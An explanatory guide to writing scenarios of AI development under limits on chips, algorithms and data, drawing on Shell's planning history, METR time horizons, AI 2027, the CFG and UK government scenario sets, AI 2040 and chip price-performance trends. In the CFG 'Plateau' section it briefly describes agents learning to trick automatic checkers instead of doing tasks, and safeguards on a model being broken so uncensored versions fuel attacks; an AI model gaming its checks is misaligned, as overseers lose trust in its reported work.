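# Writing scenarios of AI development under limits on hardware, algorithms and data

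## What a scenario of AI development is, and what limits it

A scenario of AI development is a concrete, internally consistent account of one way AI could advance, with dates and causes. Some cover a few years almost month by month, as *AI 2027* (2025) does, while others sketch several decades. Governments, companies and researchers use them to think through events with no close precedent, such as AI systems doing most of the research that produces their successors.

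The dates in a scenario of AI development depend on chips, algorithms and data, any of which can run short. Developers train AI models on specialised chips, which cost money, draw electricity and come from a small number of very expensive factories. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns, and data is what it learns from. Chips have improved for decades roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If that improvement stopped, developers would have to rely on other sources of progress, and a scenario would probably have to place many events later.

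### Scenarios, forecasts and fiction

A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability attached, and events can prove it right or wrong. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives an example, a forecast of the longest software task that the best AI model would complete about half the time at the end of 2026, measured in the hours a human engineer would need. The best figure at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the past trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecast had a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a result below about 15 and a one-in-five chance of one above about 40. Then Opus 4.6 came out, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated figure of about 12 hours. Because the forecast gave specific numbers, anyone could compare them with the new figure, and the forecaster decided that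 they had been too low.

Forecasts of this kind mostly extend the recent past, so they tend to fail together when a trend breaks. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) reports that in the summer of 1981 the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that US national output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes a scenario as an attempt to set out, in some detail, a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, and says it is not a predictive device. Scenarios are useful partly because writing out the details quickly reveals gaps in the reasoning. An analyst writing in the abstract can simply say that AI will speed up AI research, but someone writing a scenario must decide which developer achieves this first, in what year and with how many chips, and what its rivals and its government do in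 the following months.

Scenarios also help where nobody knows enough to give a probability. Fioretti (2025), in *The Structure of Scenarios*, points out that a planner can still study what each alternative would lead to, and look for different alternatives that have the same consequence. For example, a trade embargo on chips and a long technical stall at the chip factories would both leave a developer short of computing power. The developer can prepare for the shortage without knowing which cause is more likely.

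The line between scenarios and fiction is not sharp, since fiction can use dates and details too. A novelist may introduce a thinking machine without ever explaining who paid for it, but according to the Hudson Institute's text, a scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present, and the people in it should behave as real decision-makers probably would. The text also warns against staying too close to the plausible, because history is full of events that observers would have found implausible beforehand. Plausibility is an awkward standard for the writer because it varies from reader to reader. Limits on chips, money and power are firmer, since a reader who finds a scenario far-fetched can check, for example, whether the factories in it could have made the chips.

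### From RAND to Shell

The method began in the 1950s with Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military. He wrote out imagined sequences of events to study how a nuclear war might start, spread and end, and called them scenarios, a word from film and theatre. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute and applied the method to society and public policy. Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others were developing something similar in France. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the Americans came to attach likelihoods to outcomes, while the French concentrated on what should happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell knew both schools but followed neither, asking instead that a scenario be plausible.

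Shell had a practical reason to try scenarios. In 1965 it introduced a computer-driven planning system that covered only six years, which was too short for oil projects, and the system made many errors even within that period. The same year, Ted Newland, a company veteran, began a small programme of long-term studies. Pierre Wack joined him from Shell's French company, and the group finished its first formal round of scenarios in November 1971.

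The early scenarios were not much use. In France, Wack's planners combined two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, to get four scenarios. These only organised uncertainties that managers already knew about. A later set for the whole company was consistent and covered a wide range of possibilities, but top management still could not base a decision on it. Wack came to think that the planners had to separate what was already settled from what was still open.

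He called the settled part predetermined elements, meaning developments that a planner can treat as fixed in every scenario of a set because the events behind them have already happened or almost certainly will. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. The water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Anyone who knows about the rain and the river can predict this. A critical uncertainty is an open question whose answer separates one scenario from another.

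In the early 1970s, Wack's team sorted the oil-exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by their ability to spend oil income productively, and found that no country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia had large reserves, but at the output the oil companies wanted, it would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave some oil in the ground. Indonesia had a large population and an enormous need for funds, but too little oil. Demand was also rising fast. Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year and its oil consumption by about 20%. The team concluded that supply would tighten and prices would rise steeply whatever else happened, but it did not know when, how far, or how governments would react. Its main scenarios of 1972 therefore all included this disruption but differed in whether the response came from private enterprise, from government intervention,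 or not at all.

To persuade managers who expected business as usual, the team also wrote out what business as usual would require. Wack called this the "three-miracles" scenario. Explorers would have to find huge new reserves, producing countries would have to pump as much oil as their customers wanted, and no war, accident or unusual peak in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province. If the outcomes in three provinces are independent, the chance of success in all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

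The oil embargo came in October 1973. Wack's team had described the mechanism well but had placed the disruption in 1975, two years too late. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after they saw them. This history calls for a little caution because Wack ran the planning division, Wilkinson and Kupers both worked for Shell, and nobody can know how the company would have done without the scenarios.

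The distinction between predetermined elements and critical uncertainties can be applied to AI fairly easily. A chip factory already under construction is close to a predetermined element, since it will start producing chips in a few years unless something stops it. Whether AI systems can take over the difficult parts of AI research is a critical uncertainty, and scenarios based on different answers will soon diverge widely.

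### Compute and effective compute

Researchers describe the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. What a developer can afford depends on its budget and on price-performance, the computation that one dollar of hardware buys:

compute = spending × price-performance

To illustrate with round numbers, if a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, a developer with a budget of $100 million can buy 10²⁶. If the developer doubles its budget a year later and price-performance has improved by 40%, the new run can use 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as much compute. Without that improvement, the doubled budget would buy only twice as much, and the developer would need $280 million instead of $200 million to buy 2.8 times as much. In a scenario where chips stop improving, this gap compounds every year.

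Better algorithms stretch the compute further. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given result. If the factor is 3, a result that took 9 units of compute two years ago takes 1 unit today. Effective compute puts the two together:

effective compute = training compute × accumulated algorithmic gain

Suppose that over two years a developer's training runs grow fourfold, from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ operations, while algorithms improve threefold each year. The algorithmic gain over the two years is 3 × 3 = 9, so effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 9 = 36. It would still grow ninefold with no growth in hardware or budget, so the end of Moore's law alone would not end AI progress. However, the formula treats better methods and bigger machines as interchangeable, and it leaves out data, which can run short even when chips are available.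 The two factors are also not fully independent, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use chips too.

Recent evidence suggests that progress can speed up without a matching change in the growth of compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic and published its report in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the report as finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI itself. This evidence covers only one company, measured on its own version of a capability index. Still, a scenario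 that predicted Anthropic's progress over that year from its training compute alone would have missed the acceleration.

### Time horizon

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. To describe what comes out, many scenarios use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, in which success becomes less likely as the human time gets longer. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the 50% horizon and *b* for the steepness of the curve, one can write it as

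probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

When *t* equals *h* the fraction is one half, which is what a 50% time horizon means.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the model, which is usually several times faster on the tasks it can do. The model's even chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is someone new to the work, such as a freelance contractor, and an employee who knows the project would be quicker.

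The horizon has grown exponentially. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in METR's original series, according to METR (2026), while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and 8-fold at the faster one, so projected dates depend heavily on which rate is used. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations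 useful.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its older set of tasks, and in January it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, that would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. Tenfold gains also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI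 than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, succeed less often on real work than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from company data of this kind that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, so both sets of numbers can be right. The writer of a scenario in which a model has a one-week horizon should therefore specify whether that horizon applies to test tasks or real work, because a one-week horizon on real work could arrive much later.

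### The order of work

A writer first chooses the form of the scenario, then sets the limits on chips, money, electricity, algorithms and data, derives dates from them, and only then starts writing. The dates come before the story because a writer who already has a good story will be tempted to pick growth rates that fit it. The draft then needs checking for steps that break a limit or contradict each other, and somebody should score it against real events once its dates arrive.

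## Choosing the kind of scenario

Writers of AI scenarios have mostly used four forms: one likely path forward from the present, a set of contrasting futures, a story tied to a quantitative model, and a path the writer recommends. A shortage of chips or data plays a different role in each. In a forward path, it is a numerical limit that the scenario must stay within every year, while in a set of contrasting futures it usually explains why AI develops slowly in one of them.

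### One likely path, written forward

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an account of AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, wrote the most plausible 2023 he could think of, and continued this way year by year. Novelists, by contrast, often start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. In an interview published by jasmi.news, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo says that most fiction writers want to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would happen. He estimates that the work took two months at half-time.

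Writing this way gave him new ideas. Once he had written that everyone would be talking to chatbots, he had to ask what the chatbots would say about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers and that users would then demand more personality. While writing a later, unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would have a new reason to call for safety rules, since the rules would mainly slow the leader down.

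*What 2026 Looks Like* seems to have grown out of a workshop at AI Impacts, a small think tank that studies the future of AI. In its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), participants write a short future history, or vignette, ask others to comment on its realism, and keep revising it until the objections die down. One aim is to check whether an abstract view, such as that AI will cause human extinction, has at least one plausible concrete version. Kokotajlo remembers that some participants wrote dated timelines while others wrote a day in the life of a character, so an organiser should probably say beforehand which they want. The stopping rule is also weak, because reviewers can share the writer's assumptions or lack the knowledge to object. For example, they won't notice an impossible number of chips if they know nothing about chip factories.

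Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues used the forward method on a larger scale in *AI 2027* (2025). They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. Five people worked on the project full-time for more than half a year, according to jasmi.news. The team paused at the strangest part, in 2027, to play war games, and took ideas from them. More than 100 people commented on the draft. After finishing one ending, the team wrote a second, more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

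The writer of a forward path has to settle questions that nobody can answer. For the 2028 US presidential election, the *AI 2027* team asked people who work on policy in Washington, got no clear answer, and had Vice President Vance win, although they were not confident that he would even run. Each such choice makes the whole path less likely. Suppose the writer picks the likeliest continuation every year, and each has a 40% chance of being right. The chance that all five years are right is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Kokotajlo accepts that the probability of exactly the events in *AI 2027* is extremely small, but some readers took the scenario as a confident claim about what would happen. He proposes that more people write more branches. His team held a contest to encourage this, but it drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

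A writer who always chooses the most likely next step also makes the future too calm. Suppose each year has a 30% chance of a major shock, such as a war or a financial crash. The most likely outcome in any one year is then no shock, so the writer produces five quiet years in a row, though the chance of that is only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a member of the AI 2027 team, says they probably included too few crazy events and perhaps should have sampled more of them. A writer could sample them by drawing a random number for each year and adding a shock with 30% probability. The drawback, Lifland says, is that critics can then point to one very unlikely event and dismiss the rest of the scenario.

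The date in the title caused a different misunderstanding. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks, as a person can. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, were later, because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but not decades before it. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers, gives these medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 to 2035 for the others. The team was also less sure of the later parts of the story. *About Us*, by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, names April 2027 as the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, since major governments will consider extreme moves after that.

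A forward path shows a limit on inputs well because the writer has to state what developers have in every year. In *AI 2027*, GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the fictional model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷, or 200 times as many. According to the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, the *AI 2027* team projected that the leading developer's training compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 200-fold increase takes about 4.3 years. If a chip shortage cut the growth to 2.5-fold, it would take about 5.8 years, and everything that depends on Agent-1 would happen a year and a half later. The writer could not simply add 18 months to every date, because election dates would stay the same. A different president might be in office when the model arrived, and much of the story after that would need rewriting.

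### A contrasting set

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five futures instead of one. The office developed the method for an earlier set in 2023, with the help of over 70 experts. It chose five critical uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. This gave 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

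For the 2026 set, the office added the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the narratives. It scores each future from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Even a 1 for capability means AI that is substantially better than today's, because the scale covers only outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030. The office gives no likelihoods, and it leaves out any action by the UK government so that departments can add their own policies and test them.

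Two of the five futures, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", score 1 for capability, partly because inputs are limited. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power runs short, current model designs reach their limits, and there is too little good data on many specialised work tasks. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Organisations in Slow Burn often give AI limited access and autonomy, and cyber defences generally keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because computing power is scarce, and attackers generally outpace defenders. A writer should therefore not assume that a world with fewer chips is safer.

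Limits on inputs matter in the faster futures too. In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could, but people stay involved in most of them, partly because computing power is short. The office acknowledges that wide use of AI may need so much computing power, data and energy that these become a significant constraint in many futures. The office's scores don't show how severe a shortage would have to be to produce a given scenario, so a department would have to work out for itself whether, for example, chips improving by 10% a year would lead to Slow Burn.

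CFG built its set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents could speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. These give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, too many to judge one at a time, so the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not fit together. Ruling out one pair removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations, a quarter of them. CFG ruled out an escalating AI race between the US and China without automated AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains it brings. This judgement removed many possible futures at once, and it is open to doubt, since a government might start racing merely because it expects such gains. CFG also dropped some combinations because they were less relevant to policy than others, even though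 it did not consider them unlikely.

CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", developers have used up the high-quality text on the internet, and synthetic data proves expensive and ineffective. They train AI agents with software that checks their work automatically, but the agents often learn to trick the checker instead of doing the task. The US economy weakens and funding for new data centres dries up. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts a last big training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and people keep using the AI they already have. In the other the run succeeds and a rival releases a comparable model. Researchers break through its safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them in a wave of attacks. Developers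 face the same limits in both endings, and the result of the training run determines which ending follows.

CFG left chip supply and data out of its nine questions because it classed them as upstream factors, which influence the future mainly by making automated AI research more or less likely, and automated research was already on the list. This is reasonable in a general-purpose set, but it means no two scenarios differ only in chip supply. A reader who compares Plateau with a faster scenario cannot tell how much of the difference is due to data, how much to funding and how much to the agents' weaknesses.

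Sets of contrasting scenarios are also hard to prove wrong. In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress in AI capabilities has levelled off by late 2026, whereas METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up over the year to October 2026. CFG considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided against it, so nobody can say whether this mismatch counts against its judgement. The set can still help a government prepare for a later plateau.

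### A story tied to a model

Some scenario writers calculate what their stories imply. The best-known examples are the Shared Socio-economic Pathways (SSPs) from climate research. CFG describes them as combining narratives about the world's development with carefully modelled social and economic baselines. Shell has moved in this direction too, and its 2025 scenarios combine stories with a quantitative model of the energy system.

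The writer starts with a story in words and turns its claims into numbers, such as how fast budgets grow and when factories open. A model then shows what the numbers add up to, and the writer changes the story wherever the two disagree. With AI, the easiest quantity to model is training compute. CFG starts from 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, its figure for the largest training run of 2024. It has compute grow at first by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in "Take-off", its fastest scenario. It then slows this growth over time, with a rate of 0.7 in Plateau and 0.9 in Take-off, because electricity, chip factories and data become harder to find. With *C* for the starting compute, *g* for the first year's growth and *d* for the slowdown, one can write this as

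compute after *n* years = *C* × *g*ⁿ × *d*ᵐ, where *m* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Compute grows by a factor of *g* in the first year, *g* × *d* in the second and *g* × *d*² in the third. Over three years, that makes a factor of 2.5 × 1.75 × 1.225, or about 5.4, in Plateau and 3.5 × 3.15 × 2.835, or about 31, in Take-off. In the fourth year, the factor in Plateau falls to 0.86, so the largest run is smaller than the previous year's. This fits a story in which investors have stopped paying for bigger runs.

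The same formula can show when a story breaks its own limits. For Take-off, it gives a largest run of about 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which is above CFG's upper bound for that year of about 10²⁹, taken from the research group Epoch AI. The writer would have to either lower the growth rate or add more power plants and chip factories to the story and explain who paid for them. Plateau has a smaller problem. FrontierAI's run in 2027 is five times as big as that of any public model, but compute in the scenario should grow at most 2.5-fold in a year. Larger unreleased models could explain the gap, and the story could say so in one sentence.

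A model can test a story only if its numbers are chosen independently of that story. CFG based its figures partly on outside sources, but it chose the growth rates to match its stories, so those rates mostly reflect what it had already decided. Exact figures can also look more certain than they are. CFG advises readers to compare trends across its scenarios instead of relying on any one number, and it warns that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more capable AI.

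### A recommended path

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future that its writers want but do not expect. The US and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team calls this "Plan A". They again wrote year by year, but this time they decided that America would make only good choices, while every other country would follow its own interests and cheat when that benefits it, as Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The writers therefore had to find reasons for China to sign. They argue that China has similar worries about AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

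Writing a plan out like this makes its weak steps easier to find, a check that the team calls "scenario scrutiny". Kokotajlo himself has already found a weak step this way. He told Lawfare in an interview that he may regret having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation within the US would probably come first and would make a deal more likely.

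The rule about America also hides a large part of the problem. A reader, Tóth Csaba, commented on the announcement of *AI 2040* that politicians would have to adopt the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and of the race with China by 2028. He also asked why the US government would not simply take over the AI companies. The team thinks that its plan, Plan A, will probably not happen. Hamamoto reports estimates of 3% to 15% from five team members, while a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Hamamoto also reports that the five consider a race at nearly full speed the most likely path, at 25% to 50%. A government could reasonably pursue Plan A at these odds, but if it prepared only for Plan A, it would probably be unprepared for what happened.

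When a scenario recommends a path, the limit on inputs can be a policy. Under Plan A, the two governments control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

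However, chips are plentiful under the plan. Hamamoto reports that the world's computing power in the scenario reaches the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, by 2034. The governments prefer bigger training runs to better algorithms because they can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. This choice could create a hardware overhang, meaning installed computing power that a new algorithm could use at once. If the deal collapsed, whoever held the data centres could use them for unrestricted AI research.

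Plan A also depends on how fast chips improve. Alexander writes that better chips and algorithms will eventually let an academic computing cluster train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not find every cluster. The two countries therefore have at most a few decades to finish what they want to do under the deal. If Moore's law ended, only the algorithms would keep improving, and the deal could probably last longer. A writer who moved Plan A into such a world would have to work out new dates.

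### Matching the form to the purpose

A contrasting set of scenarios is best for testing a policy, because a policy that works in only one future may fail if a different one occurs. A ban on chip exports might work well in Take-Off, where the US is trying to stay ahead of China, but do harm in Slow Burn, where China is gaining ground through manufacturing and low prices. The set must leave out the policy being tested, as the Government Office for Science does with UK policy. Someone who is still designing a policy will learn more from a recommended path, which shows whether each step could follow from the one before. It needs a second path in which nobody adopts the policy, so that readers can see what the policy changed.

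Writing forward works better for finding surprises, ideally with several people working separately and adding some unlikely events at random. The resulting scenario may be very improbable as a whole, but this does not matter if it contains a problem nobody had thought of.

A scenario meant as a prediction also needs a forward path, with dates from a model and a separate probability for each important claim. It helps to write more than one such scenario. Kokotajlo says his team gave its scenarios different default years for superintelligence, 2027 in the first and 2030 in the second, because it was unsure of the timing.

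To explore what a limit would do, such as the end of Moore's law, the writer should base the story on a model and write two versions. Chips keep improving at their past rate in one version and stop improving in the other. Budgets, algorithms and data start out the same in both, so any difference between the stories comes from the chips.

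## Setting the limit on chip progress

A writer who wants two versions of a scenario, one with improving chips and one with stalled chips, has to give each a yearly growth rate for price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Moore's law, the obvious source, doesn't give this rate because it concerns transistors. People also use the name for at least three different claims. One of these stopped being true about 20 years ago, yet AI chips have improved quickly since then.

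### Transistors, cost and power

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years, which is the version most people know. Both versions cover only how many transistors a chip holds.

Moore's 1965 graph also concerned cost. A large chip is more likely to contain a defect, so beyond a certain size each working transistor becomes more expensive. As the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) explains, Moore plotted the number of transistors per chip at which each transistor was cheapest. In this sense, Moore's law holds only while transistors keep getting cheaper. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, breaks the cost down as follows:

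cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit of silicon area × area per transistor

Every few years, chip makers introduce a new generation of manufacturing technology, called a node. Each node traditionally made the smallest features on a chip 30% shorter, which halved the area of a transistor, because 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5. The cost of processing each unit area of silicon rose only slowly, partly because factories occasionally switched to larger wafers, so each node roughly halved the cost of a transistor. At that rate, the cost falls 21% a year if nodes arrive every three years and almost 30% a year if they arrive every two.

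The claim about power is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. When a transistor becomes 30% shorter, it can switch about 40% faster and use half the power. Twice as many transistors then fit on the chip, so the chip runs faster without drawing more power.

### Which claims have ended

Dennard scaling broke down first, around 2003 and 2004. Processors began to need disproportionately more power to run at higher speeds, and removing the heat required expensive cooling. Intel and others stopped relying on higher clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead. Flamm measured the effect on one set of standard test programs, where Intel's desktop processors improved by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, about a third a year until 2004, and only 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concludes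 that power had become the main limit on the performance of a single processor.

The evidence on cheaper transistors is more mixed. From about 2012, companies that design chips but pay others to make them, including Nvidia and AMD, complained that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or not at all. Both companies kept their graphics chips at 28 nanometres (nm) for five years, skipping the next node. Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google told a conference in 2023 that the cost per transistor had stayed flat from one generation to the next since 28 nm. Or-Bach had made the same claim in 2014, but he runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, so he stands to gain if ordinary shrinking ends.

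By contrast, Intel told investors in 2015 that its cost per transistor had fallen by 89% between 2002 and 2014, and that the fall had sped up at the last node. Flamm finds these figures puzzling because the area per transistor shrinks by the same 38% at five nodes in a row, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) also challenge the idea of a sharp slowdown, arguing that the official US price index probably became biased after the early 2000s and missed some of the fall in processor prices. Flamm still concludes that cost declines have slowed greatly. For AI chips, the experience of Nvidia and AMD is probably a better guide than Intel's, since outside manufacturers make most AI chips. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that the cost per transistor is now rising at the newest nodes, but this is one analyst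 firm's estimate.

The number of transistors per chip is still growing, though more slowly than Moore predicted. Intel's two-year cycle of new manufacturing processes ended in 2014. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, plans to start production with a process called A14 in 2028. The news site Focus Taiwan reports that A14 should fit almost 20% more logic into a given area than the 2 nm process, the most advanced that TSMC had in mass production in July 2026. Even over only the two years from 2026 to 2028, that is less than 10% a year, whereas doubling every two years requires 41%. TSMC (2026) says that its next process, A13, due in 2029, will save 6% of the area compared with A14.

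These dates are fairly firm because the work starts years ahead. According to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026), TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei says that developing a node like A14 and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years. The dates can still slip by a year or so. In April, TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reported that the A16 node had moved from 2026 to 2027, but in May a TSMC vice president said it was still on track for the second half of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan.

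### Why AI chips kept improving

The performance that AI chips offer per dollar has risen much faster than transistor costs have fallen. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, a gain of about 49% a year over the nine years to 2025. Chip designers achieved much of this gain by using transistors differently.

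One method is lower-precision arithmetic. Halving the number of bits in each number usually lets a chip do twice as many operations per second. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and for 4-bit numbers in 2024. Lower precision explains part of "Huang's law", the claim that AI chips became 1,000 times faster in eight years, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object that this figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the new one. The change of precision accounts for a factor of about 4, and a feature that skips zeros in the data accounts for another factor of 2. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%.

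The numbers used in training can't get much shorter. Halving 4 bits twice leaves one bit, the minimum, so the usual rule allows a further gain of about a factor of four. Models may stop learning well before numbers get that short. A developer that still trains with 16-bit numbers could gain more by catching up, but only once.

Specialised circuits have also helped. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, which do the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in AI. In one clock cycle, the first version could multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers and add a third, which takes 64 multiplications and additions, while an ordinary core does one of each. Together with the 16-bit hardware of the year before, Tensor Cores made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times faster. Nvidia also freed space on its chips by cutting back the 64-bit circuits used for scientific computing, and in 2025 AMD's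 best chip was about 63 times faster than Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia cannot free much more space this way.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give a rough idea of how much further specialisation could go. Nvidia's H100 (2022) has 80 billion transistors and can complete about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, or one for every 148,000 transistors. If a third of the chip serves this kind of arithmetic, the figure is still almost 50,000 transistors per operation, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Removing all the overhead would gain a factor of about ten, or about six years of growth at 49% a year. Real chips need some of that overhead to move data and control the work, and a chip with less of it can do fewer kinds of work. A scenario in which a very different algorithm replaces today's methods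 should allow for specialised chips running it badly.

Designers can also put more silicon in each package. The machine that prints chips can expose only a limited area at a time, called the reticle, which sets the maximum size of a single chip. Since 2024 Nvidia has joined two chips into one processor to get around this limit. TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages. It plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory, and expects a 40-reticle system in 2029. Packages can still grow much larger, but this will improve price-performance less than the increase in size suggests, since a package with twice as much silicon will probably cost about twice as much. The savings come from faster connections and from using smaller chips, which are less likely to have defects.

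### How fast price-performance is growing

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted a curve with constant yearly growth to each measure. The second column of the table uses the prices they could find.

| Measure | Growth per year | Growth per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 41% |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 31% |
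| Memory capacity | 23% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 8% |

Speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, but launch prices rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly. The prices are the weakest part of the data. Large customers negotiate their own deals, Nvidia often publishes no price, and the team had to leave about a third of the chips out of its per-dollar figures.

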